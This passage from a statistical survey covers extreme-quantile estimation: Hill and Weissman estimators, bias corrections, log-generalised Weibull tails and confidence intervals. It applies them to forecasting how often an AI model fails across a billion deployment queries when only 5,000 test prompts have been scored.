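Squared bias grows with k and variance shrinks, so some k in between minimises their sum. For the tail index, Ferreira and de Vries use a formula of Hall and Welsh from 1985:

k ≈ [γ²(1 − ρ)²/(2|ρ|c²)]^(1/(1 + 2|ρ|)) · n^(2|ρ|/(1 + 2|ρ|)).

With 5,000 observations, this gives 368 for the distribution above and 55 for Student's t with four degrees of freedom, where c is about 0.48. Many applied studies instead take a fixed percentage of the sample (Danielsson, Ergun and de Vries, 2024, *Tail Index Estimation*), but no single percentage would suit both of these tails.

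Even at the best k, the Hill estimator has a bias of 1/√(2|ρ|) standard errors, which is 0.7 for ρ = −1 and 1.4 for ρ = −0.25. A nominal 95% interval that ignores this bias covers the true index about 89% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. Ferreira and de Vries shift the interval to compensate. They choose the direction by comparing the Hill estimate at a large k with the average of the estimates at smaller ones, since a positive bias makes the estimates rise with k. In their simulations with samples of 2,000, this gave the right direction at least 91% of the time. They apply the same shift to the quantile estimate, whose bias comes mostly from the Hill estimator when the target is far into the tail.

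For γ above zero, the best k for an extreme quantile is asymptotically the same as the best k for the tail index, according to a result cited by Ferreira and de Vries. Extrapolation multiplies both the bias and the standard deviation of the Hill estimator by log d, so a more distant target does not change the balance between them. In the worked case, the best k, calculated from the exact biases, is about 350 for γ and 360 for the log of the one-in-a-billion level.

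The best k for a quantile exceeds the best k for γ by more when the quantile is nearer or the tail settles slowly, because the tail's curvature then offsets more of Hill's bias. For one tail with ρ = −0.25 and a sample of 5,000, the best k for γ is about 290. The formulas for bias and variance put the best k at about 500 for the level that one draw in 5,000 exceeds, and at about 340 for the level that one in a billion exceeds.

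These numbers depend on γ, ρ and c, which are unknown in practice. Ferreira, de Haan and Peng (2003), in *On optimising the estimation of high quantiles of a probability distribution*, choose k for the quantile directly, with a bootstrap that extends Hall and Weissman's. They call the quantile where the extrapolation starts the "anchor quantile" and stress how much accuracy depends on it.

Danielsson and colleagues avoid asymptotic error formulas, which they find often choose k badly in finite samples. For each candidate k, they fit Weissman's line and use it to predict the levels of the largest observations, with u · (k/j)^γ̂ as the prediction for the j-th largest. They then pick the k that minimizes the largest absolute gap between predicted and observed levels. Measuring the gap in levels instead of probabilities gives more weight to the far tail, where a tiny difference in probability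 is a large difference in level. Using the maximum gap keeps the many ordinary observations from outweighing the few extreme ones. When γ is above 1, they recommend measuring the gap in probabilities instead.

They tested the rule on samples of 10,000 in which only the top 1% or so followed a power law and the rest were exponential. The rule kept k within the power-law part in 93% of samples for γ = 1, but in only 59% for γ = 0.25. They have no proof that the resulting estimate of the tail index converges to the true value. Distant targets also call for caution, because the biggest gap will often be at one of the two or three largest observations, which vary most from sample to sample, and a good fit there is still weak evidence about a level thousands of times rarer.

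An older method is to plot the Hill estimate against k and choose k from the first flat stretch. Allouche and colleagues automate this with an algorithm that picks two random values of k, splits the range between them in half, keeps the half where the estimates vary less, and repeats the splitting until one value is left. It runs this whole procedure 10,000 times and takes the median. However, the plot can be flat even where the estimates are wrong, because the bias can change very slowly with k, as it does when ρ = −0.25.

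### Using two values of k

The refined Weissman estimator of Allouche and colleagues makes the two terms in the bias formula cancel completely. The original method uses the same k for the threshold and for the Hill estimate, but nothing in the derivation requires this. If the Hill estimate uses only the k′ largest observations, its bias is A(n/k′)/(1 − ρ), which is smaller when k′ is smaller. The curvature between the threshold and the target still depends on k. So one can lower k′ until Hill's bias, multiplied by log d, is exactly as large as the curvature:

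k′ = k · [(−ρ/(1 − ρ)) · log d/(1 − d^ρ)]^(1/ρ).

In practice the calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose k, take the (k+1)-th largest observation as the threshold u, and compute d = k/(np).
2. Estimate ρ from the data.
3. Put d and the estimated ρ into the formula for k′, and round down.
4. Compute the Hill estimate from the k′ largest observations, measured against the (k′+1)-th largest.
5. Raise d to the power of that estimate and multiply by the original threshold u.

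For ρ = −1 and a distant target, k′ is close to 2k/log d. In the worked case with k = 1,000, log d is 19.1 and k′ is 104. The population Hill value at k′ = 104 is 0.5053, and the estimated level is 1% too low, whereas the original formula gives a level 2.7 times too high.

The refinement removes most of the precision along with the bias. The Hill estimate now uses 104 observations, so chance error multiplies or divides the level by up to 6.3, slightly more than for the original estimator with k = 100. On the log scale, the refined estimator's smallest root mean squared error, which combines bias and chance error, is about 0.60 in this example, against 0.57 for the original at its best k. The refinement does protect against a bad choice of k. With k = 3,000, the original estimate is 130 times too high, while the refined one is 14% too low.

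That comparison uses the true ρ. By default, ρ is estimated from 4,958 of the 5,000 observations, so the estimate depends mostly on the body of the distribution. In the worked case, an estimate of −0.5 would reduce k′ to only 24, while an estimate of −2 would give a k′ of 280 and a level 18% too high.

The method also uses very few observations when the bias is worst. With k = 1,000, a target probability of one in a billion and ρ = −0.25, the formula leaves only four for the Hill estimate. As ρ approaches zero, k′ approaches 2.7k/√d, which is less than one in this example. The same problem appears in the limit theorem for the refined estimator, which requires (log d)^(1 + 1/(2|ρ|)) to be small compared with √k. For small |ρ|, this condition is much harder to meet than the original estimator's. In simulations, Allouche and colleagues found the refined estimator the most accurate more often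 than its rivals, but those simulations used probabilities of 1/n and 1/(2n), for which log d is modest.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

The corrected Weissman estimator, which Gomes and Pestana (2007) introduced in *A Sturdy Reduced-Bias Extreme Quantile (VaR) Estimator*, keeps a single k. It needs an estimate of the size of the departure from a power law as well as its speed. Writing A(t) = γβt^ρ, the quantity to estimate is β. The first step removes the estimated bias from the Hill estimate:

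γ̂c = γ̂ · [1 − β̂ · (n/k)^ρ̂/(1 − ρ̂)].

The second adjusts the extrapolation for the tail's curvature:

q̂(p) = u · [d · exp(β̂ · (n/k)^ρ̂ · (d^ρ̂ − 1)/ρ̂)]^γ̂c.

In the worked case β is 1. With the true β and ρ and k = 1,000, the corrected tail index is 0.502 and the estimated level is 3% too high. The chance factor stays near 1.8 because the Hill estimate still uses all 1,000 observations. *Corrected-Hill versus partially reduced-bias value-at-risk estimation* (Gomes, Caeiro and colleagues, 2019) gives the corresponding theorem for the version that corrects only the Hill estimate. If the estimates of β and ρ converge fast enough, then in the limit the quantile error has the same variance as with the ordinary Hill estimate, but no bias.

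So in theory the corrected estimator is far better than the refined one, which discards nine tenths of the observations above the threshold to achieve much the same bias. But β must be estimated from the sample, and any error in the estimate enters the exponent. When the true β is 1, an estimate of 0.5 makes the level too high by a factor of 1.7, and an estimate of 1.5 makes it too low by a factor of 1.6. The refined estimator does not need β, which multiplies both biases equally and cancels when they are compared. At k = 3,000, where the second-order description is poor, the corrected estimate is 75% too high even with the right β and ρ.

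### When the tail is not a power law

Both corrections assume that the tail eventually behaves like a power law. The tail of the lognormal distribution, that of e^Z for a standard normal Z, never does, and its γ in the general classification is zero. Yet with k = 1,000 out of 5,000, its population Hill value is 0.558, the same to three digits as in the worked case. Further out in the tail, at k = 100, the lognormal's Hill value is 0.367 and the worked case's is 0.505, a gap of nearly three standard errors.

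A lognormal variable exceeds 402 with probability one in a billion. Weissman's formula with population values puts this quantile at 3,740 for k = 100 and about 1,230 for k = 10. Reducing k moves the threshold outwards and shrinks the error, but the estimate is still about three times too high when only ten observations are used. A Hill estimate that keeps falling as k shrinks therefore suggests that the model may not fit the tail, in which case choosing a smaller k may not be enough.

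The definition of a heavy tail holds y fixed, but in extrapolation y is the ratio d, which grows without limit. The usual remedy is to add a condition on the speed of convergence, such as the second-order condition. In *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles* (2016), de Valk instead replaces the original assumption, with targets such as p = 1/n² in mind.

De Valk finds the power law adequate when γ is positive, since the error in the log quantile becomes negligible relative to the log distance extrapolated. The case against it applies to samples for which γ may be zero. For γ = 0 the classical theory offers only the exponential tail for extrapolation, and conditions that guarantee its accuracy at such distances exclude both the normal and the lognormal distribution. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error associated with the estimation of extreme quantiles* finds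 a similar contrast. The extrapolation error of Weissman's formula behaves the same way for all heavy tails, while the error of the exponential-tail formula behaves differently across three groups of distributions with γ = 0.

De Valk's alternative is the log-generalised Weibull tail, or log-GW tail. It measures distance by the ratio of the logarithms of the probabilities,

λ = log(1/p)/log(n/k),

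so going from 0.01 to 0.0001 is a doubling. From k = 100 out of 5,000 to one in a billion, λ is 5.3, whereas d is 20 million. The extrapolated level is

u · exp(g · (λ^θ − 1)/θ),

where g is a scale and θ a shape, and log λ replaces the fraction when θ is zero. Setting θ = 1 and g = γ · log(n/k) gives back Weissman's formula. The lognormal has θ = 0.5 and the normal θ = 0, while values above 1 describe tails heavier than any power law. On the plot with two logarithmic axes, the straight line becomes a curve whose bend the data can determine.

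De Valk's simplest estimator needs only three order statistics. One version uses the levels exceeded by 2%, 14% and 38% of the sample, where each share is the square root of the one before. Setting the log-ratio between the two higher levels equal to 2^θ times the log-ratio between the two lower ones determines θ, and either log-ratio then gives g. With the lognormal's population quantiles, θ is 0.37 instead of 0.5, and the estimated one-in-a-billion level is 22% too low. This is much more accurate than Weissman's estimate, which was nine times too high.

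The same calculation is badly wrong for the tail 1/(1 + x²). It gives θ as 0.69 when it should be 1, and estimates the level as 2,570 when it should be 31,623. Starting from the levels exceeded with probability 0.2%, 4.5% and 21%, the estimate is still too low by a factor of two and a half. So the more flexible curve removes a large overestimate for one distribution but introduces a large underestimate for another, and an underestimate is more dangerous in a forecast of rare harm.

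De Valk proves that the estimator converges only in a weak sense, in terms of the ratio of log probabilities. One draw in 6.6 million exceeds the level of 2,570, which is 150 times more often than intended, yet on the log scale this is an error of only 24%. De Valk acknowledges this weakness and says that a guarantee for the ratio of the probabilities themselves would be preferable. Proving one requires a further assumption about the speed of convergence. That assumption is restrictive for the three-point estimator, which cannot move its lowest level far into the tail. It always starts from at least the n^(3/4) largest observations, or about 595 out of 5,000.

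The simulations in de Valk's paper are more favourable than these two calculations. For p = 1/n², the log-GW estimator did much better than a standard generalised Pareto estimator on normal and lognormal samples. On two heavy-tailed distributions it did about as well, though with more spread in small samples. However, for each sample size, both methods used the k that minimised their error against the known truth, which is impossible with real data. De Valk calls it premature to draw conclusions from so few examples, asks for better accuracy in small samples, and leaves tails with a finite upper limit largely unexamined.

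Later estimators address some of these problems. *A high quantile estimator based on the log-generalized Weibull tail limit* uses the Hill estimator instead of three order statistics and reports less bias and better precision. *An extreme quantile estimator for the log-generalized Weibull-tail model* proposes another estimator and proves that it is asymptotically normal. El Methni and Girard (2024), in *A Refined Extreme Quantile Estimator*, extend the method of using two different values of k to Weibull-type tails, the class that includes the normal distribution.

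A power law can also hold over a long range and then stop at a ceiling. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, adapt Weissman's formula to this case:

q̂(p) = u · [(D + k/n)/(D + p)]^γ̂.

Here D is the odds that a draw would exceed the ceiling if the power law continued past it. When D = 0, this is Weissman's formula. When D is above zero, the level stops rising once p is much smaller than D. Estimating γ also requires a different estimator, because the ceiling removes the largest log-ratios and so lowers the ordinary Hill estimate. For the 21 deadliest of 124 earthquakes, the Hill estimate is 1.1 and the estimate that allows for a ceiling is 2.3.

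Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska proposed a simple test for a ceiling, which calculates how many observations the fitted power law predicts above the sample maximum, k · (u/X₍₁₎)^(1/γ̂). If that number is m, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m). When m is 3, the chance is 5%, and a power law without a ceiling becomes hard to believe. But the test can detect a ceiling only if the largest observations come close to it. Beirlant and colleagues use the term light truncation for a ceiling so far above the threshold that it hardly affects the data. Weissman's formula then fits the sample well but overestimates every quantile close to the ceiling.

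## An error budget for 5,000 prompts and a billion queries

Chance error alone can make a forecast for a billion queries very uncertain. To isolate it, suppose the scores follow an exact Pareto law above the threshold and the test prompts are independent draws from the queries users will send. A developer tests n = 5,000 prompts and fits the tail to the k = 100 highest scores. A reply counts as a failure if it scores above a fixed level x, which happens for one query in a billion.

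Here np is 0.000005, so the extrapolation ratio d is 20 million and log d is 16.8. If γ is 0.5, the failure level is about 4,500 times the threshold, while the highest of the 5,000 scores is typically about ten times the threshold.

### From the tail index to the number of failures

With k = 100, the standard error of the Hill estimate is a tenth of γ, so an estimate that is 10% off is nothing unusual. Ignoring the small error in the threshold, the estimated failure probability differs from the true one by a factor of

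p̂/p = d^(1 − γ/γ̂).

If γ̂ is 10% too high, the exponent is 0.091 and the estimated probability is 4.6 times too high. If γ̂ is 10% too low, the estimate is 6.5 times too low.

The variance formula gives the log probability a standard deviation of 1.68, nearly all of it from the tail index. The approximate 95% interval is therefore ±1.96 × 1.68 = ±3.3 on the log scale. Since e^3.3 is 27, the interval for the probability runs from 1/27 of the estimate to 27 times the estimate. When γ is 0.5, the corresponding factor for the level that one query in a billion exceeds is the square root of 27, or about 5.2.

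Suppose the developer's estimate is exactly right, at one failure per billion queries. The interval for a deployment of a billion queries runs from 0.037 to 27 expected failures. The chance of at least one failure is under 4% at the lower end and nearly 100% at the upper end. A service that handles three billion queries a day reaches a trillion in about a year, and the interval for a trillion queries runs from 37 to 27,000 expected failures.

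The next table gives the 95% factor for other deployment sizes and other values of k, still with 5,000 prompts. Each row uses the failure rate at which we would expect one failure in a deployment of that size.

| Queries in the deployment | k = 30 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| 1 million | 23 | 7.0 | 2.1 |
| 1 billion | 270 | 27 | 3.3 |
| 1 trillion | 3,200 | 105 | 5.0 |

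Jones and colleagues argue that forecasts for deployments too large to test need only slightly more extrapolation on a plot with logarithmic axes. They leave estimates of the uncertainty to future work. Going from a million queries to a billion is only three more tenfold steps on such a plot, but it widens the interval for a Weissman fit with k = 100 from a factor of 7 in each direction to a factor of 27.

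The last column looks much better, but it requires the power law to hold over the top fifth of all prompts. In the previous section's worked case, the power law did not hold over that range, and the bias at k = 1,000 was larger than the chance error.

### How many prompts would be enough

More prompts allow a larger k without moving the threshold further into the body of the distribution. If k stays at 2% of the sample, d stays at 20 million and the width of the interval on the log scale shrinks like 1/√n. Ten thousand prompts bring the factor down from 27 to 10. To reach a factor of 2, k has to satisfy

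1.96 · 16.84/√k = log 2,

where 16.84 is the square root of 1 + (log d)². The solution is a k of about 2,270, which takes about 113,000 prompts. An interval of 10% each way would take six million.

Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of 2 by counting failures directly requires observing about eight failures, which takes about eight billion prompts at a rate of one failure per billion. Under an exact power law, extrapolation achieves the same accuracy with about 70,000 times fewer prompts.

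These numbers also depend on the prompts being independent. Drees, writing about extreme quantiles of time series, warns that an upper confidence bound that ignores dependence will often greatly underestimate the risk. If reworded templates doubled the variance of the log probability, the factor at k = 100 would be about 107 instead of 27.

### Exact intervals from the gamma distribution

Under an exact Pareto law, the log-ratios are exponential, so kγ̂/γ is a sum of k independent exponential variables with mean 1. This sum has a gamma distribution with shape k, whatever γ is, so the Hill estimate γ̂ needs no normal approximation. For k = 100, γ̂/γ lies between 0.814 and 1.205 in 95% of samples.

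Call these two limits g₁ and g₂. An interval for the tail index runs from γ̂/g₂ to γ̂/g₁. For the level exceeded with probability p, the limits are

u · d^(γ̂/g₂) and u · d^(γ̂/g₁).

For the probability of exceeding a fixed level x, they are

p̂(x) · d^(1 − g₂) and p̂(x) · d^(1 − g₁),

where d is now k divided by n·p̂(x), since the true probability is unknown. With an estimate of one failure per billion, the interval runs from 0.032 to 23 failures. The interval for the one-in-a-billion level, with γ̂ = 0.5, runs from 4.2 times below the estimate to 6.9 times above it.

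Both calculations treat the threshold's position as known, which makes little difference when extrapolating this far. For any continuous distribution, the probability of exceeding the (k+1)-th largest of n draws has a known beta distribution. Simulating pairs of beta and gamma values therefore gives limits that also account for the error in the threshold's position.

The gamma interval is lopsided, increasingly so as k shrinks. At k = 30 it extends a factor of 430 below the estimated probability and a factor of 160 above it, while the normal approximation gives a factor of 270 in both directions. The width also depends on the estimate. A sample that gives too low a probability also gives too large a d, which widens the interval and partly compensates for the error.

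### Intervals from the likelihood

A likelihood interval keeps every value of the parameter under which the data are not much less probable than under the best-fitting value. For the tail index, Haeusler and Segers (2005), in *Assessing Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index by Edgeworth Expansions*, write the drop in fit as

D(γ) = 2k · [γ̂/γ − 1 − log(γ̂/γ)].

The 95% interval contains every γ for which D(γ) is at most 3.84. At k = 100, the ratio γ̂/γ ranges from 0.817 to 1.209 within this interval, nearly the same as the limits from the gamma distribution. For an estimate of one failure per billion, the interval is 0.030 to 22 failures per billion.

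Haeusler and Segers compare this interval with two simpler ones, the Wald interval γ̂ · (1 ± 1.96/√k) and the score interval γ̂ / (1 ± 1.96/√k). They derive how far each interval's coverage, the share of samples in which it contains the true value, departs from the nominal level. Where bias is negligible, the coverage of a nominal 95% Wald interval is about 50/k percentage points too low, or 1.7 points at k = 30. The score interval's coverage is about 6/k points too high, and the likelihood interval's is only 2/k points too low. These predictions were close to the coverage in their simulation of 10,000 samples from an exact Pareto law, where the Wald interval was the least reliable.

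The same comparison applies to extrapolation. Substituting the Wald limits for γ into Weissman's formula gives the usual log-scale interval for the quantile. Substituting the score limits into the tail-probability formula gives the interval that extends a factor of 27 either side of the estimate, apart from the small threshold term. The simple interval for the probability therefore has almost exactly the right coverage at k = 100, but its misses are uneven, with the true probability above the upper end in about 1.9% of samples and below the lower end in about 3.0%.

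Peng and Qi (2006), in *Confidence Regions for High Quantiles of a Heavy Tailed Distribution*, apply the likelihood method directly to the quantile. For each candidate level, they find the best-fitting power law that gives the target probability of exceeding that level, and they keep the level if this restriction does not worsen the fit too much. They also propose data tilting, which reweights the observations. For each candidate level, they find the weights closest to equal that make the level the target quantile of the fitted tail, and they exclude the level from the confidence region if those weights are very unequal.

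### Intervals from the bootstrap

The bootstrap can replace these formulas. It recomputes the threshold, the Hill estimate and the failure probability in each of perhaps a thousand resamples of 5,000 scores. The middle 95% of the resulting probabilities is the percentile interval.

Litvinova and Silvapulle (2020), in *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index*, prove that resamples of the original size give valid intervals in the limit. Their theorem assumes that the bias is negligible, so it is consistent with the earlier point that such resamples cannot estimate the Hill estimator's bias. For the failure probability, the theorem also requires log d to be small compared with √k, but in this example log d is 16.8 and √k is 10. de Haan and Zhou (2024), in *Bootstrapping Extreme Value Estimators*, prove a similar result for estimators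 of the tail index based on observations above a high threshold.

The percentile interval can also be skewed in the wrong direction. If the resampled Hill estimates vary around the original as gamma theory predicts, an estimate of one failure per billion has an interval from about 0.02 to 17.5 failures per billion, but the exact upper limit is 23. Scaling each resampled error by that resample's own log d before reading off the limits corrects this.

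Litvinova and Silvapulle use an estimator of γ that can also be zero or negative, which avoids assuming a heavy tail but makes forecasts far beyond the data much less precise. With k = 100 and a true γ of 0.5, their limiting variance implies a 95% factor of more than 500 for a one-in-a-billion probability, compared with 27 for the Weissman estimator. Most of the Weissman forecast's apparent precision therefore comes from assuming that the tail is heavy.

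### Why symmetric intervals mislead

Many programs report an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the failure probability this is p̂ · (1 ± 3.3), so an estimate of one failure per billion has an interval from −2.3 to 4.3 failures per billion. Negative values are impossible, and cutting the interval off at zero makes it look reassuringly narrow.

| Method, k = 100 | Lower end, failures per billion | Upper end |
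|---|---|---|
| Symmetric on the raw scale | −2.3 | 4.3 |
| Symmetric on the log scale | 0.037 | 27 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.030 | 22 |
| Exact gamma distribution | 0.032 | 23 |

The upper end is the more serious problem. Under an exact Pareto law, the raw-scale interval misses the true probability in about one sample in five, instead of the intended one in twenty. Whenever it misses, it underestimates the risk, because its negative lower end cannot exceed the true probability.

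Quantiles have the same problem. Sasaki and Wang (2022), in *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile*, use a symmetric raw-scale interval for the Weissman quantile and widen it to allow for bias. With γ̂ = 0.5 and k = 100, the lower end of that interval at the one-in-a-billion level would be negative even without the widening. They study the 99% quantile, where the errors are small enough that the choice of scale matters much less.

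### Coverage in published simulations

Peng and Qi drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations from each of six heavy-tailed distributions and built 90% intervals for the levels exceeded with probability 0.01 and 0.001. Data tilting generally had the most accurate coverage, especially at large k, where bias affected it less than it did the other two methods. Its intervals were also usually the shortest. A likelihood method for quantiles that uses no tail model covered the true level only 76% of the time at 0.01 and 60% at 0.001.

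They also show that their log-scale interval falls short of its nominal coverage by an amount proportional to 1/(log d)², and conclude that coverage for high quantiles is not very accurate in general. This shortfall comes from leaving the threshold's error out of the variance. For a 90% interval, it is about 6.5 percentage points at d = 5 but less than 0.1 percentage points at d = 20 million. Keeping the 1 in the variance formula removes the shortfall at order 1/(log d)².

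No confidence interval method is best in every case. In simulations by Litvinova and Silvapulle (2022), the bootstrap did better overall than data tilting for high quantiles, but not always, and they recommend using the two side by side. Buitendag, Beirlant and de Wet (2020), in *Confidence intervals for extreme Pareto‐type quantiles*, report more accurate coverage from intervals based on a new pivotal quantity, a combination of the data and the unknown quantile whose limiting distribution does not depend on the unknowns. They also derive intervals from a saddle-point approximation, which is often more accurate than a normal approximation in small samples.

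In Sasaki and Wang's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals for the 99% quantile contained the true value in 90% to 93% of samples when the tail was exactly Pareto, but in as few as 78% when it was not. Allowing for the worst plausible bias raised coverage to at least 95% throughout, but made the intervals 1.7 to 2.5 times as long.

They also prove that some such allowance is unavoidable. If an interval for the tail index keeps its coverage over a family of tails near the Pareto law, its average length must be at least a fixed multiple of the worst bias within that family. The size of this bias cannot be determined from the data, so somebody has to choose a bound. Sasaki and Wang suggest 10% of the tail index as a rule of thumb. In the billion-query example, this allowance alone multiplies or divides the failure probability by about 5.4. Chance error alone gives a factor of 27, and adding the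 allowance raises it to about 150. More prompts cannot bring the factor below 5.4 if the allowance stays at 10%.

Deuber, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, found that normal and bootstrap intervals for the difference between two Weissman quantiles both had coverage close to the nominal 90%. Their largest samples also had 5,000 observations, but the rarest level they estimated at that size was about one in 8,500. With their choice of k, about 254, log d/√k is 0.38. It is 1.68 in the billion-query example, so their simulations provide little evidence about coverage for a forecast that far out.

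### What zero failures in 5,000 trials shows

The developer could also ignore the scores and simply count failures. Suppose there are none. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^5000. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5000) ≈ 3/5,000 = 0.0006.

If none of the 5,000 prompts produces a failure, 3/5,000 = 0.0006 is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. The 3 is −log 0.05, rounded from 2.996, and the shortcut is often called the rule of three. The bound requires independent and representative prompts, but no assumption about the shape of the tail.

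A limit of 0.0006 is about 600,000 failures per billion queries. If the Weissman fit estimates one failure per billion, its one-sided 95% upper bound, computed on the log scale, is about 16 per billion, nearly 40,000 times lower. Testing alone would need about 190 million prompts without a failure to reach the same bound.

The two bounds differ so much because the Weissman fit estimates the failure rate from the 100 highest scores, none of which reached the failure level. If the power law holds from the threshold to the failure level, the lower of the two bounds is justified. If it breaks down in between, a failure rate far above 16 per billion is compatible with everything the developer has observed. The zero-failure bound remains valid in that case, but it is the same whether the model fails once in a billion queries or once in 10,000. A model with the higher rate would pass a test of 5,000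 prompts without a failure about 61% of the time.

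## Simulations in which the true tail is known

In a simulation, the researcher picks the distribution and can therefore calculate the true quantile, then draw a thousand samples, apply an estimator to each and measure the errors. This shows how the estimator performs in cases the limit theorems leave open, such as with 500 observations or with a k chosen from the data. It cannot show whether real scores have a tail like the simulated one. The results also hold only for the distance extrapolated, which is short in most published simulations.

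### Eight estimators at the edge of the sample

Allouche and colleagues compared their refined estimator with the original and six others on 48 heavy-tailed distributions from seven families, with γ between 1/8 and 1 and ρ between −2 and −1/8. They drew 1,000 samples of 500 observations from each distribution and estimated the levels exceeded with probability 1/500 and 1/1,000, for a total of 96 configurations.

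The refined estimator uses a smaller k for the tail index than for the threshold. The corrected estimator adjusts both the index and the extrapolation for estimated bias. The other five bias-reduced estimators adjust only the index. One starts from the Hill estimator, and four from a generalisation that averages powers of the ratios X/u instead of their logarithms. All eight estimators used the paper's automatic search for a flat stretch in the plot of estimates to choose k.

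The score is the average squared relative error. An estimator that always returned zero would score 1, and Allouche and colleagues treat any score of 1 or more as unacceptable. All eight estimators had unacceptable scores at both targets for the Burr distribution with γ = 0.5 and ρ = −1/8. Across the other 94 configurations, the refined estimator scored best in 30, the corrected one in 24 and the original in 8. Two of the five index-only corrections were, between them, best in 30 of the remaining 32.

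The methods differ more clearly in how often they failed, meaning they scored 1 or more, than in how often they won. The original estimator failed in 56 of the 96 configurations, the corrected one in 16, the refined one in 2, and each of the other five in 4 to 6. The refined estimator did especially well where the tail approaches a power law slowly, with the best score in 15 of the 19 ranked configurations with ρ = −1/8.

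The next table gives the typical relative error (the square root of the score) for the level that one draw in 500 exceeds.

| Distribution | γ | ρ | Original | Refined | Corrected | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burr with tail 1/(1 + x²) | 0.5 | −1 | 92% | 32% | 31% | 40% |
| Fréchet | 0.5 | −1 | 47% | 29% | 24% | 29% |
| Student's t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.25 | −0.5 | over 100% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
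| Generalised Pareto | 0.25 | −0.25 | over 100% | 30% | over 100% | 18% |

Much of the original estimator's error comes from the choice of k. The first row uses the same distribution as the earlier bias calculations, so one can calculate the error of Weissman's formula for a fixed k. With k = 60, its typical error is about 36%, close to the refined estimator's. An error of 92% is roughly what k = 220 would give, nearly half of the sample. Nobody working with real data knows that 60 is a good choice, so an estimator that tolerates a bad k has an advantage. But the ranking compares combinations of an estimator and a rule for choosing k, and a different rule could change it.

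The set of distributions also affects the count of wins. Allouche and colleagues left out two families at γ = 1 because every estimator had failed on them in preliminary runs. Three of the Burr distributions are rescaled copies of the three generalised Pareto ones, and because the estimators do not depend on the unit of measurement, the count includes these cases twice. Without the copies, the refined estimator has one fewer win but still ranks first.

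A bigger limitation for rare-event forecasts is that both targets lie barely beyond the sample. A sample of 500 has a 63% chance of including a value above the one-in-500 level and a 39% chance of including one above the one-in-1,000 level. The extrapolation ratio d is k for the nearer target and 2k for the further one, so it stays below 1,000, compared with 20 million in the billion-query example. The estimators may rank differently at that distance. For the tail 1/(1 + x²), the refined estimator was slightly less accurate than the original at one in a billion when each used its best k.

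### Counting against extrapolation

In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025) study how many observations are enough to estimate p to within 10% of its true value in 95% of samples. The table gives the sample sizes that their theorems show to be sufficient when p is one in a million.

| Method or assumption | Growth as p shrinks | Sufficient observations |
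|---|---|---|
| Direct counting | 1/p | 1.1 billion |
| Normal, variance known | log(1/p) | 22,000 |
| Normal, mean and variance unknown | log²(1/p) | 190,000 |
| Exponential | log²(1/p) | 150,000 |
| Pareto, lowest value known | log²(1/p) | 150,000 |
| Pareto, lowest value unknown | log²(1/p) | 200,000 |

The proofs have the same two steps. The first is to find how accurate the fitted parameters must be for the probability to be within 10%. For the Pareto law, log p is inversely proportional to γ, so the relative error in γ can be at most about 0.1/log(1/p), or 0.7% here. The second is to bound the chance of larger errors, which gives the sample size. Errors in γ shrink like 1/√n, so log(1/p) appears squared in the sample size.

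These bounds are loose, and the simulations needed fewer observations. The normal approximation gives about 384 million observations for counting and 73,000 for a Pareto law with a known lowest value. Knowing that the whole distribution is Pareto reduces the required sample by a factor of about 5,000.

Ahn and colleagues also question allowing the estimate to miss in 5% of samples. A very cautious planner who assumes the worst in those samples must plan for a risk of at least 5%, however small p is. Reducing the allowance to one in a million would address this and multiply the sufficient sample size by only about four.

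The advantage disappears in their results for the generalised Pareto distribution,

S(x) = (1 + γ(x − x₀)/β)^(−1/γ) for x ≥ x₀,

which is a Pareto law with a scale β and a movable starting point x₀. They assume that x₀ is known. They estimate γ with a version of the Hill estimator that selects k automatically, and they get β from γ and a robust estimate of the mean. The sufficient sample size now grows like (log(1/p)/0.1) to the power (1 + 2γ)/γ. The exponent is 4 at γ = 0.5 and 6 at γ = 0.25. For a one-in-a-million probability, the fourth power alone is about 360 million, and an unspecified constant multiplies it.

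In simulations by Ahn and colleagues with γ = 0.5, counting needed fewer observations than this estimator for probabilities of about one in a million and above, even though the data followed the fitted family exactly. They conclude that counting may be preferable to extreme value methods for probabilities as low as one in a million. They add that practitioners often apply these methods to probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 100, where counting may be the most reliable choice.

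But the result depends heavily on their estimator. The Hill estimator treats the data as a pure power law, whereas the generalised Pareto distribution with x₀ = 0 approaches one slowly, with ρ = −γ. Maximum likelihood uses the full formula and avoids the resulting bias. Its standard large-sample variance implies that about 430,000 observations are enough for 10% accuracy at γ = 0.5, whereas counting needs nearly 900 times as many. The simulation also uses γ = 0.5, just outside the range of their theorem, which requires γ below 0.5 so that the variance is finite. The infinite variance at 0.5 makes the estimate of the mean, and hence of β, less reliable.

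### A billion draws and an error above 10%

In their most striking case, Ahn and colleagues sampled from a density proportional to (log(1 + x)/(1 + x))³ and fitted a generalised Pareto distribution above many different thresholds. Even with more than a billion draws, their estimate of a probability of about one in a million was off by more than 10%. They report this in a sentence, without the data.

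When log(1 + X) has a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 2, the tail of X has γ = 0.5. A power of the logarithm multiplies the power law, so ρ is zero and convergence is of the slowest kind. The gamma distribution makes the errors of Weissman's formula easy to calculate.

With a billion draws and a threshold that one draw in 1,000 exceeds, the estimated one-in-a-million probability is typically 28% too high. It is 7% too high with a threshold that one draw in 10,000 exceeds, and 0.4% too high with one that one draw in 100,000 exceeds. At this last threshold, k is 10,000 and chance error adds about 5% each way, so Weissman's formula would meet the 10% standard if the threshold were chosen well. But there would be little reason to use it, because a billion draws include about 1,000 of the one-in-a-million events, and counting them gives an error of about 6% each way.

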